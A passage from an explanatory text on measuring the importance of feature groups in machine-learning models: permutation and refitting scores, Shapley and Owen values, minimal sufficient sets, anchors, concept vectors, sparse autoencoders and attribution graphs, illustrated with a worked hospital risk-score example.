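| Second | 2.57 | 5.90 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| Third | 1.75 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

If we refit the model without each group in turn, only the third appears to matter, but if we refit it with each group alone, the third matters least. Both results are correct, and together they show that the first two groups are valuable but interchangeable. The permutation scores also rank the third group last, but they don't show that a new model would need only one of the other two. Au and colleagues therefore recommend refitting when groups are strongly correlated and permutation, which is faster, when they are nearly independent.

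Refitting doesn't remove every distortion. In a simulation where groups had equal influence but different internal correlations, the refitting scores were more robust than the permutation scores but still differed between the groups.

The scores can disagree in similar ways on real data. In one dataset of 129 fossil fuel samples, the task is to predict heat value from humidity, 134 measurements of ultraviolet and visible light, and 231 measurements of near-infrared light. A random forest using only the ultraviolet and visible measurements had a squared error 15.74 lower than guessing the average. Permuting those measurements in the full model raised the error by only 2.85, and refitting the forest without them lowered it by 2.14. An analyst could fairly describe this group as informative, slightly useful or harmful, depending on the question.

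A score that doesn't match the question can lead to bad advice. *From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* (Kaiser, Klein and Kaack, 2024) predicts bicycle traffic in Berlin from 184 features in eight groups, such as weather, infrastructure, bike-sharing records and data from Strava, an app in which cyclists record their rides. It permutes each group and finds Strava data the most important, well ahead of bike-sharing. It states that it aims to help city officials judge which data sources are essential to obtain. But permuting a group measures how much the existing model relies on it, not how well a model trained without it would predict. Strava and bike-sharing data both record actual cycling, so a model trained without Strava might use bike-sharing data to make up some of the loss. Only refitting the model without Strava data could show how much.

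### How certain the scores are

Au and colleagues also applied their scores to psychology, using smartphone data from 624 people. The 1,821 features fell into five groups: app use, overall phone use, communication, music and mobility. A random forest used them to predict questionnaire scores for conscientiousness, the tendency to be reliable, orderly and cautious. App use scored highest on all four measures. A procedure that repeatedly adds the most useful group added app use first in 82 of 100 runs and overall phone use first in the other 18.

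The scores are small, however. Permuting app use raised the squared error by 0.028, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across ten splits of the data. A forest refitted with app use alone reduced the error by 0.041 compared with predicting the average, but the standard deviation was 0.069. Its error was still about 0.52, so most of the variation in conscientiousness remained unexplained. The permutation score varied less partly because it uses the same model for both error measurements, whereas refitting compares models trained on different features.

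A standard deviation across splits describes how much a score varies, but it is not a confidence interval for the group's importance. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, by Williamson and colleagues, provides such intervals. It defines a group's importance as the difference between the best accuracy achievable with all features and the best achievable without the group. An analyst can estimate both accuracies with any sufficiently good training method. The usual formula for the interval fails when a group's importance is exactly zero. Williamson and colleagues solve this by estimating the two accuracies on separate parts of the data, which makes the estimate of importance less precise.

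When a model has thousands of correlated features, Chamma and colleagues replace a whole group with values that fit the remaining features and test whether the rise in error is larger than expected by chance. In their simulations, the method kept false positives under control even when the groups were highly correlated.

Chamma and colleagues test a particular trained model, whereas an interval from the framework of Williamson and colleagues concerns the best possible predictions. The interval can therefore show that a group carries information the other features lack, even if the hospital's own model does not use it.

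## Dividing an output among groups

For the hospital patient whose inputs are all 1, changing both blood tests to 0 lowers the risk score by 7, and changing the referral to 0 lowers it by 4. These drops add up to 11, although the score is only 10, because the point for having both inflammation and a referral disappears in either case and so is counted twice. To get shares that add up to the score, we need a rule for dividing that point. The most widely used rule comes from Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1953 for games in which players cooperate to earn a payoff (Hart 2008, *Shapley Value*).

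### Averaging over orders

Suppose all three inputs start at 0 and a program switches them to the patient's values one at a time. Each input gets credit for the resulting change in the score. The credit depends on the order, because a second positive test adds nothing after the first. The Shapley value of an input is its average credit over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

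| Order | Credit to a1 | Credit to a2 | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, b | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| a1, b, a2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| a2, a1, b | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| a2, b, a1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| b, a1, a2 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| b, a2, a1 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Average | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

The credits in each row add up to 10, so the averages do too. The formula gives 6 points for inflammation and only 3 for a referral, but the referral ranks first because the two tests detect the same inflammation and the credit for it is divided between them.

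Listing every order soon becomes impractical, but many orders give a feature the same credit. What matters is only which features the program has already switched on. Call that set S, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S keep their values. (How the program fills in the others affects v; here it uses 0.) With p features, |S|!(p − |S| − 1)! of the p! orders put exactly the features in S before feature i. The Shapley value is therefore

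φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|!(p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

For a1, the possible sets are the empty set, {a2}, {b} and {a2, b}. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and a1 adds 6, 0, 7 and 0 to them, so its weighted average contribution is again 3.17.

### Why this average and not another

Shapley showed that only one rule satisfies a short list of requirements, or axioms. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) puts them in plain words:

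- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: identical players get identical shares.
- Dummy (or null player): a player that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Additivity: the rule is compatible with combining games. If a score is the sum of two other scores, each player's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

We can see why only one answer meets these requirements by splitting the hospital's score into bonuses, each added only when all the inputs it requires are present.

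| Inputs required | Bonus |
|---|---|
| a1 | 6 |
| a2 | 6 |
| b | 3 |
| a1 and a2 | −6 |
| a1 and b | 1 |
| a2 and b | 1 |
| a1, a2 and b | −1 |

For any patient, the bonuses add up to the right score. The −6 stops inflammation from counting twice when both tests are positive, and the −1 does the same for the extra point. Additivity lets us divide each bonus separately. Inputs that a bonus doesn't require get none of it, and the required ones split it equally, by symmetry and efficiency. The first test therefore gets 6 − 3 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 3.17, and the referral gets 3 + 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 3.67. We can split any table of scores into bonuses this way, so no other rule satisfies all four axioms.

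### Whole groups as players

The axioms don't determine what the players are. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) points out that an analyst can apply the method at any scale, for instance to images instead of pixels or words instead of tokens. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, use the same formula but switch whole groups of features on and off. The resulting group Shapley values satisfy the four axioms with groups as the players.

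In the hospital example, the two tests are one player and the referral is the other, so there are only two orders in which to add them. If the tests come first, they add 6 and the referral adds 4. If the referral comes first, it adds 3 and the tests add 7. On average, the tests add 6.5 and the referral adds 3.5, so inflammation now ranks first.

Jullum and colleagues tried the method on 10,302 car insurance records. They trained a random forest to predict whether a customer would make a claim, and divided its 23 features into personal information, track record and information about the car. The average predicted probability was 0.273. For a 37-year-old father with ten points on his driving record and a recently revoked licence, the track record raised the prediction considerably. For a 60-year-old doctor with three recent claims and a red sports car, personal information lowered the prediction,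 while his track record and, to a lesser extent, his car raised it. These explanations are easy to read, but the single number for personal information, which includes income, age, sex and distance to work, doesn't show which of these lowered the doctor's prediction. The explanations could also sound sensible without describing the forest correctly.

Au and colleagues apply the same rule to a model's accuracy over a population. With only two groups, each group's score is the average of its two permutation scores, one with the other group intact and one with the other group scrambled. In the hospital's population, the tests score 21.19 and the referral 6.19. In the simulation where one group was a near-copy of another, they obtained 4.12 and 4.01 for those two groups and 1.54 for the third, which is the same ranking as the permutation scores gave.

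### Dividing a group's share among its members

The 6.5 doesn't show how much each test contributed. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, divides a group's share among its members. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) describes it as an average over only those orders in which each group's members stay together. For the hospital, this excludes the two orders in which the referral comes between the tests. In the remaining four orders, the first test adds 6, 0, 7 and 0, so its Owen value is 3.25. The second test's value is also 3.25, and the referral's is still 3.5.

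The members' values always add up to the group's value. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains this with an equivalent two-step calculation. The program first calculates what the group's Shapley value would be if only some of its members were available, then divides the group's full value among the members according to how much each adds. With only one of the blood tests, the group's value would already be 6.5, and adding the other would not change it, so each gets half. The paper applies the method to networks that make predictions from a series of events, where the values of an event's features add up to the event's value.

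However, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) note in *Dimensions of Power* that Owen values violate symmetry, because two features that affect the output identically can get different values if they belong to different groups. If an analyst groups the first blood test with the referral and leaves the second on its own, the first test gets 3.25 and the second gets 3, although swapping the tests never changes the hospital's score.

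Groups can also contain smaller groups. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends Owen values to several levels, so a program can divide credit among large regions of an image, then among smaller regions inside them, and finally among pixels. *ShapBPT* (2026) also uses nested regions, which it derives from the image itself.

### Why adding up single values gives a different answer

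An analyst could skip the group calculation and add up the Shapley values of a group's members. For the two tests this gives 6.33, slightly less than the 6.5 from the group calculation. With either method, the tests get all of any bonus that requires only tests and half of any bonus that requires one test and the referral. The methods differ on the bonus of −1 that requires all three inputs. The tests get two-thirds of it when all three inputs are separate players but only half when the tests are one player, which accounts for the difference of 1/6 of a point.

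In general, adding up single values divides a joint effect according to how many features each group supplies, while the group value divides it equally among the groups involved. The two methods therefore give the same result if every joint effect that crosses groups uses the same number of features from each group involved. Effects of one feature from each of two groups meet this condition, and Au and colleagues show algebraically that such effects cancel out of the difference between the two results. Effects of three or more features usually don't cancel completely. This also explains the earlier credit example, in which late payments got 2/3 by adding and 1/2 as a group. The effect that required all three inputs was +1, so adding gave the larger number.

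Jullum and colleagues prove that the methods agree under two stricter conditions: the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because their paper uses conditional replacement, which creates joint effects in v between correlated groups even if the model only adds their separate functions.

Their simulations with ten features mostly confirm this. Stronger correlation between features widened the gap even without interactions, but strong correlation inside groups had little effect if the groups were only weakly correlated with each other. Puzzlingly, a nonlinear model whose interactions each involved just two features showed a large gap even when all features were independent, though according to the algebra it should have been zero. Sampling error may be responsible, since Jullum and colleagues estimated each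 value of v from 1,000 random draws.

They see no reason to prefer adding, because the sums are not proper Shapley values for the groups and take longer to compute. One advantage of adding is that a group's sum stays the same however the analyst groups the other features, while its Shapley value can change. The second test has a Shapley value of 3.17 when all the inputs are separate, but 3 when the analyst merges the other two. For this reason, Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing group values from different partitions.

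Chen and colleagues raise a more serious problem with adding the shares of individual features. In one of their models, the risk of default rises with the number of late payments and the amount owed, and falls with an external credit score. When a customer's number of late payments rises from 2 to 4, the sum for the two late-payment features falls from 1.33 to 1.17, while their group value stays at 1. Chen and colleagues call this fall absurd, though it can be explained. The predicted risk is almost exactly 1 in both cases, and the good credit score offsets less of it when there are more late payments, so the score's share shrinks from −0.33 to −0.17. Still, a lender would mislead this customer by saying that late payments now counted for less.

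### Summing and rescaling for genes

When a model has thousands of inputs, adding up their individual values may be the only practical option. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* approximates each gene's value with a fast method for neural networks, adds up the values in each gene set, then multiplies all the sums by the same factor, as described earlier. In the example of the overlapping groups, whose sums of 6 and 7 should total 10, the rescaled values are 4.62 and 5.38.

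The paper tested the rule on two networks that process gene expression data. One predicted Alzheimer's disease with an AUC of 0.959, and the other predicted the stage of breast tumours with an AUC of 0.932. For Alzheimer's disease, the important gene sets included the citric acid cycle, a central part of how cells produce energy, which other researchers had found to be disturbed in patients' brains. For breast cancer, they included purine metabolism, which had distinguished a highly metastatic cell line from a less metastatic one. These matches make the gene sets plausible leads for research, but they don't show that the rule divided the networks' outputs correctly among the gene sets. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* warns that the method isn't guaranteed to satisfy the axioms, and suggests using it for debugging and for finding leads for further study.

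Rescaling can also go wrong when some attributions are negative. Suppose three genes have attributions of 4, −3 and 1, which add up to 2, and the gene with −3 belongs to two sets, one with each of the other genes. The sets get 1 and −2, which add up to −1. To restore the total of 2, the rule has to multiply both by −2, so the set that raised the output now appears to lower it, and vice versa.

### Reporting joint effects separately

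An analyst can report a joint effect as a separate number, called an interaction score, instead of dividing it between the groups. For two groups, this is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. In the hospital example it is 10 − 6 − 3 + 0 = 1. The analyst could then report that inflammation adds 6 points, the referral adds 3, and having both adds 1 more, which matches the formula exactly. The group Shapley values of 6.5 and 3.5 each include half of this extra point, and a reader can't tell from them that the groups interact.

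Such reports are harder to read when they score single features instead of groups. The interaction between the first test and the referral is 1 if the second test is negative and 0 if it is positive, because a positive second test already secures the extra point. An analyst must choose one of these numbers, average them, or add an effect for all three inputs together. The number of scores also grows quickly with the number of features. Five groups have 10 pairs, but 50 features have 1,225, before counting larger combinations.

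Au and colleagues suggest an indicator that takes less computation, the gap between a group's value and the sum of its members' values. They interpret it as a measure of joint effects of three or more features across groups. For the tests, this gap is only 1/6, although the interaction between the tests and the referral is 1. Interactions can also exist when the gap is zero, because the gap never includes effects between pairs, and effects among three or more features can cancel each other.

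### What the calculation costs

An exact calculation for p features requires the model's output for 2^p sets of features. With 50 features, that is about 1.1 quadrillion sets. If each set took a thousandth of a second, the calculation would take about 36,000 years. Dividing the features into five groups leaves only 32 sets, which would take 0.03 seconds. Jullum and colleagues report that grouping reduces the computation in this case by a factor of more than 10^13.

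Owen values fall between these extremes. If the 50 features form five groups of ten, the program only has to split one group at a time, while the others are either wholly in or wholly out. That leaves about 82,000 sets, which take about 82 seconds to evaluate at the same speed. Some special cases are faster still. For the scores that *What Moved the Alarm Score?* studies, with players in groups of two, the time to compute all the exact Owen values grows with the fourth power of the number of groups, not exponentially.

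A program can also estimate single-feature values from a random sample of feature orders. With 50 features, sampling 1,000 orders takes about 50,000 runs of the model. Jullum and colleagues doubt that sampling remains accurate enough with hundreds or thousands of features, and sampling doesn't make a long list of values easier to read.

### Whether the axioms say what a contribution is

The axioms determine how to divide a total among groups, but not whether it should be divided. A doctor might want to know how much lower the patient's score would be without inflammation, which is 7, or how much inflammation would add for a patient with no referral, which is 6. The group Shapley value, 6.5, is the average of these two numbers and doesn't correspond to any change that could happen to a patient.

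In an example from Naudot and colleagues, an output is 1 if only the first of three features is present, or only the other two, and 0 otherwise. All three features have a Shapley value of 0 because their positive and negative effects cancel. Yet when all three are present, removing the first changes the output from 0 to 1. Naudot and colleagues also point out that a group can get a high value either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually, and the value doesn't show which.

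One defence of the axioms is that other scores have gaps too. In the hospital example, removing one input at a time lowers the patient's score by 0, 0 and 4, which leaves 6 of the 10 points unexplained. Naudot and colleagues argue that axioms are useful because they make explicit what a method guarantees, so users can choose a method that suits the task. Efficiency is a sensible requirement if a hospital must account for the whole score, but not if the doctor wants to know what would happen without inflammation.

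Grouping can also bring the two kinds of answer closer together. Naudot and colleagues prove that if adding a player always raises the output, a positive Shapley value guarantees that removing the player from the full set lowers it. The single blood tests don't meet this condition, because removing either one from the full set changes nothing, even though each has a Shapley value of 3.17. As groups, the tests and the referral do meet it. With only two groups, the hospital could also publish the outputs for all four combinations (0, 6, 3 and 10) instead of choosing a single score, and the doctor could work out whichever answer she needs.

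## Finding the sets of features that fix a decision

Suppose the hospital orders further tests for every patient with a risk score of 6 or more. The patient whose inputs are all 1 scores 10, so she gets the tests. If she asks which of her inputs led to that decision, the hospital can name a set of inputs instead of giving a number for each one.

### Sufficient sets and change sets

A set of features is sufficient for a decision if the model makes the same decision whenever those features keep their values, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would make it insufficient.

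A change set is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the decision while the other features stay fixed. It is minimal if no smaller part of it could do so. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists other names for minimal sufficient sets, including abductive explanations, prime implicant explanations and sufficient reasons. Minimal change sets are also called contrastive explanations.

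In the hospital example, one positive blood test gives at least 6 points whatever the other inputs are, so {a1} and {a2} are each a minimal sufficient set. A referral alone gives only 3 points. Both tests have to change to bring the patient's score below 6, so {a1, a2} is the only minimal change set. The referral appears in none of these sets, although it had the largest Shapley value of the three inputs (3.67).

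Both answers are right. The Shapley values divide the score, and a referral does add 3 or 4 points to it. The sets concern whether the score reaches 6, and a referral never changes that, because patients without inflammation score 0 or 3 and patients with it score 6 or 10. If we computed Shapley values for the decision instead, counting further tests as 1 and no further tests as 0, the referral would get 0 and each blood test would get 1/2. The two answers differ because they explain different outputs, not because one uses sets and the other uses numbers.

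The sets also depend on where the hospital draws the line, even for the same patient and formula.

| Score needed for further tests | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | {a1}, {a2}, {b} | {a1, a2, b} |
| 6 | {a1}, {a2} | {a1, a2} |
| 7 | {a1, b}, {a2, b} | {b}, {a1, a2} |

### Why the two kinds of set overlap

In each row of the table, every sufficient set must share at least one feature with every change set. If two such sets had no feature in common, we could vary all the features in the change set while keeping the sufficient set fixed. The decision would then have to stay the same and also be able to change, which is impossible.

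Conversely, a set is sufficient if it contains at least one feature from every minimal change set. The features outside it can't include a complete change set, so freeing them all can't alter the decision. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore exactly the minimal sets that overlap every minimal change set, and vice versa. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this relation for machine-learning models. At a threshold of 7, for example, the minimal change sets are {b} and {a1, a2}, so a sufficient set needs the referral and one of the tests.

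A feature therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal change set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. The relation also lets a program collect whichever kind of set is easier to find and calculate the other kind from it. For decision trees, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can list all minimal change sets in time polynomial in the size of the tree, which is not true of the minimal sufficient sets.

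### How a program finds them

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to find a minimal sufficient set. A program starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing each one, it calls a verifier, a second program that either proves that the decision can't change or finds an input that changes it. If the verifier finds such an input, the first program fixes the feature again. The features still fixed at the end form a minimal sufficient set.

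For the hospital's patient, the program might free a1 first, since a2 still guarantees the decision. It then tries to free a2, but with both tests free the score can fall to 3, so it fixes a2 again. Finally it frees b and returns {a2}. If it had started with a2, it would have returned {a1}. The program must check each feature together with those it has already freed, because freeing either test alone preserves the decision but freeing both can change it.

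To find a minimal change set, the program instead starts with all features free and fixes them one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if the decision can still change. Here it can fix b but neither test, which leaves {a1, a2} free.

A minimal set can be larger than the smallest possible one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy classifier for which one feature is sufficient alone and the other two are sufficient together. Both sets are minimal, but one is twice as large. In real networks, the order in which the program tries the features can make a similar difference to the set's size. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, ran the procedure on a small network that recognises traffic signs. The sets averaged 737 features with one ordering and 352 with another.

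Finding a smallest set is even harder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) proves that for neural networks this problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than the NP-complete problems. Even if a program could instantly check whether a given set fixes the decision, searching through the possible sets would still be difficult.

### What a guarantee costs for neural networks

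A verifier has to cover every allowed input, not just a sample. This verification problem is NP-complete for neural networks, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the network. The standard procedure also needs one call to the verifier per feature, so a small image of a handwritten digit takes 784 calls.

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computing time by first working on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and keep track of the error, so that the small network outputs a range that always contains the original's output. A set that is sufficient for the small network is therefore also sufficient for the original. If the small network is too coarse to show whether a set is sufficient, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits and from 1,838 to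 1,181 seconds for small photographs of objects. For traffic signs it fell from six and a half hours to just under three.

In practice, engineers give the verifier a time limit. If it runs out of time on a feature, the standard procedure keeps that feature in the set. The set still guarantees the decision, but it may not be minimal. De Palma and colleagues note that provably minimal sets have been computed only for networks with about 20 to 60 non-linear units. For larger networks, they propose marking the undecided features separately and letting them vary in later checks, which makes it easier to find inputs that change the decision.

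The table gives their average results for handwritten digits. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the guarantee holds only if no free pixel changes by more than the amount shown. For the two larger networks, the unit counts are those for colour images, and the averages cover only ten and three images respectively.

| Non-linear units | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels in the set, out of 784 | Undecided pixels among them | Time per image |
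|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | not separated | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | not separated | 48 seconds |
| 24,600 | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 10 minutes |
| 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 74 minutes |

On the largest network, the standard procedure took about four hours per digit and found no input that changed the decision, so it could not show that any pixel in its set was needed. The new method is much faster and finds such inputs. But a reader can learn little about what the network relied on from a set that covers more than half the picture.

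Boumazouza and colleagues free pixels in batches instead of checking them one by one. Their program encloses the network's output between linear bounds, so that each pixel has a worst-case effect and these effects add up. It frees a batch of pixels whose combined effect is too small to overturn the decision, then recalculates the bounds, which are now tighter, and looks for another batch. They applied this to a network with five convolutional layers that classifies photographs of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network, while theirs took about 32 minutes per image and freed 476 pixels on average. A version with an extra step to free the remaining pixels individually freed only 241 on average, which is odd because that step should only add to the total. The two averages may cover different images.

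Other recent results suggest that the methods are far from routine use. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the established program VeriX failed on most image tasks when the networks had 200 neurons per hidden layer. The paper's own method produces logical formulas instead of sets of pixels, and a single explanation can take up hundreds of megabytes.

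### Which inputs the guarantee covers

In the original definition, free features can take any value in their range. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) still uses that definition. Most work on images allows only small changes to the free features, because allowing the full range makes verification harder and the sets larger.

Because of this restriction, the guarantee is better evidence of how stable a decision is than of which part of the image produced it. In a photograph of a mole, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.05 can't remove a ruler, so a set that guarantees the diagnosis under such changes doesn't show whether the diagnosis would be the same without the ruler. In the extreme case where no small change to any pixels alters the decision, the empty set is sufficient, even though the classifier must have relied on something in the image. Boumazouza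 and colleagues leave such images out of their main comparison.

### Anchors and sufficient input subsets

Two older methods can handle any model but give up the guarantee. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule that fixes some features so that the model nearly always makes the same decision when the others vary. Their program samples inputs that satisfy the rule to estimate how often the decision stays the same, and accepts the rule if the share is high enough, for instance 95%. In their user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more accurately and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations or none.

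An anchor can include features that no minimal sufficient set contains. Suppose 96% of the hospital's referred patients have a positive blood test, and the program samples from real patients. The referral alone then passes as an anchor, because 96% of referred patients score 6 or more. This anchor helps predict the model's decision, but someone could wrongly conclude from it that the referral brought the score up to 6. The Alan Turing Institute also notes that the method has to divide continuous features into ranges, needs many samples, and sometimes finds no rule that is reliable enough.

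In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features whose values lead to the same decision when all the others are missing. Their program masks features one at a time, choosing the one whose loss lowers the output least. It then restores them in reverse order until the output passes the decision threshold, sets the restored features aside and searches the rest for another subset.

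With 0 as the value for a masked input and a threshold of 6, this gives {a1} and {a2}, the same as the guaranteed sets. They match because 0 is always the value that lowers the score most in this formula. If a fourth input subtracted 4 points for patients taking a certain medication, one positive test would still appear sufficient with that input masked as 0, but a patient with one positive test who takes the medication could score only 2. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) partly addresses this problem by requiring a set to pass with several kinds of masking, such as laying it over a different image.

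Bassan and colleagues checked how often the two faster methods, anchors and sufficient input subsets, return sets that really are sufficient. On handwritten digits, at most 25% of the sets from either method passed. On traffic signs, 17% of the anchors and 6% of the sufficient input subsets passed, and on photographs of objects, 3% and 0% did. The test is strict, since a single exception fails a set and neither method is guaranteed to avoid exceptions. Still, the sets these methods return usually don't guarantee the model's decision.

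There may be good reasons to accept a few exceptions. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) compared sets for 50 images of handwritten digits and found that relaxing the guarantee even slightly made them much simpler. A doctor who wants to know what a model usually relies on may learn more from a short rule with a few exceptions than from a guaranteed set of several hundred pixels. But a high probability isn't enough if someone, such as an attacker, might deliberately search for an exception.

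### Decisions with several sufficient sets

The patient's decision is overdetermined, because either blood test would have been enough without the other. Philosophers discuss this problem using cases such as two arsonists who each start a fire that would have burned down the forest by itself. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013) counts each arsonist's act as an explanation of the forest burning down, but not the two acts together, because the pair includes more than is needed. A report that named only one of these explanations would be incomplete.

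Image classifiers often make overdetermined decisions too. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides each photograph into 49 patches and searches for minimal combinations of patches that keep at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence when the other patches are blurred or blank. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) searched 5,000 photographs and found that about 30% had more than one such combination, counting only those that shared at most one patch. The search does not try every combination, so the true share may be higher.

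Many programs return only one set, and their users may not realise that there are others. The sufficient input subsets method returns a collection of sets, but these never overlap. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the method would therefore miss a second explanation that shares a word with the first. After finding "tastes" and "good", for example, it would miss "tastes" and "refreshing". The same happens in the hospital example if the threshold is 7. Once the program has set aside one test and the referral, the other test alone scores only 6, so the program stops and reports only one of the two sufficient sets.

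If there are only a few minimal sufficient sets, an analyst can list them all. The change sets are worth reporting too. A patient who hears only that {a1} was sufficient might ask the hospital to repeat that test, but a negative result would not alter the decision. If she also hears that {a1, a2} is a change set, she can see that both results would have to be different.

The analyst can also treat the blood tests as one group, inflammation. At a threshold of 6, this group is then the only minimal sufficient set and the only minimal change set, because the grouping matches the redundancy in the formula. If the analyst groups the first test with the referral instead, there are again two sufficient sets, that group and the second test.

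Listing every set becomes impractical when many features can replace one another. Suppose a model approves a loan if at least ten of twenty indicators are favourable, and all twenty are favourable for one applicant. Any ten of them form a minimal sufficient set, so there are 184,756 such sets, and any eleven form a minimal change set. Printing only one set of ten would wrongly suggest that the other ten indicators mattered less. "Any ten of these twenty were enough" is a short and exact description, but someone has to notice the pattern across the sets to find it.

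## Groups of internal features in neural networks

Analysts can group what a network computes from its inputs, as well as the inputs themselves, such as pixels and blood tests. Suppose a language model, a network that predicts the next token of a text, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so grouping its words can't show whether the model used the fact that Dallas is in Texas. To find out, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers that its units pass to later layers.

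Researchers look for internal features in neural networks. An internal feature is a unit, or a direction in a layer's activations, that responds to a recognisable pattern, such as text about Texas. Moving in a direction means changing all the layer's activations in fixed proportions. If the model identifies a state and then recalls its capital, that is a high-level fact about the model, stated in terms of internal features.

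The word "feature" causes some confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for a component of the network and for the property that the component responds to. A researcher may label a component "Texas" when it responds to something narrower, such as Texan law.

### Testing for a concept chosen in advance

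Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues at Google introduced in 2018, measure how sensitive an output is to a concept that the analyst chooses. To test whether a skin classifier is sensitive to rulers, an analyst would take four steps:

1. Collect some photographs with rulers and some without.
2. Run them all through the classifier and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the ruler side, is the concept activation vector.
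4. Take other photographs and calculate how fast the melanoma score changes when their activations move slightly in that direction.

If h is the melanoma score as a function of the layer's activations z, and v is the vector, then

sensitivity = (gradient of h at z) · v

The usual global score is the share of photographs in a class for which this number is positive. A score of 0.9 for melanomas means that a small step towards "ruler" raises the output for 90% of the melanoma photographs.

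The method lets a dermatologist define a concept by collecting examples, without marking any pixels. But the global score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so a score of 0.9 could come entirely from tiny effects. If most of the example photographs with rulers also show melanomas, the vector will point partly towards melanomas. A linear classifier can often separate even two random sets of photographs, so analysts compare their vector with vectors from random sets. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists inconsistency and high variance among the problems researchers have found with concept-based explanations.

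An analyst also has to think of rulers before testing for them. Other methods start from the network's activations and look for concepts afterwards.

### Learning a dictionary of internal features

Interpreting single units rarely works, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. This is likely because networks represent more concepts than they have units. For example, a layer with two units might represent Texas as the activations (1, 0), capitals as (0, 1) and music as (−1, −1). Both Texas and music change the first unit, so its value alone doesn't show which is present.

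A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them 0, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. Training minimises

rebuilding error + λ × penalty for numbers above 0

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each place in the list is one internal feature, and the whole set is a dictionary. In the two-unit example, the activations (1, 0) could mean Texas at strength 1, or Texas at strength 2 with capitals and music at strength 1 each. Both rebuild the activations exactly, but the penalty favours Texas alone. To label an internal feature, people read the passages that activate it most strongly and check which next words it makes more likely.

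A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what part of a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding activations (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained one with 30 million internal features for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 235 features were active for each token, and the normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

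The internal features in a dictionary are often narrower than the concept an analyst has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for an internal feature active on all twelve, but found none. Larger dictionaries gave more specific internal features, so a single concept can be spread over many of them. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one, leaving the general one to cover something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Analysts therefore face the same problem as with near-duplicate blood tests, and the usual solution is again to group the features.

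Sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful internal features even in untrained networks, so giving a feature a sensible label doesn't prove much by itself. Researchers also have to show that the feature affects the output.

### Tracing influence from the prompt to the output

An attribution graph shows how internal features influence each other and the output on one prompt. In a language model, some layers process the information at each token's position, and attention layers move information between positions. Ameisen and colleagues replace the processing layers with a transcoder. For the prompt under study, they then correct each of the transcoder's reconstruction errors and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from earlier ones.

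With these adjustments, the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. Direct influences also become linear:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 1.5, the influence is 3. The influences on t add up to its total input, so the graph divides that total among its sources without Shapley values.

The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the program removes whatever has little influence on the output, directly or through other nodes. In one example, 236 nodes remained at a loose setting and 55 at the default. The graph's completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

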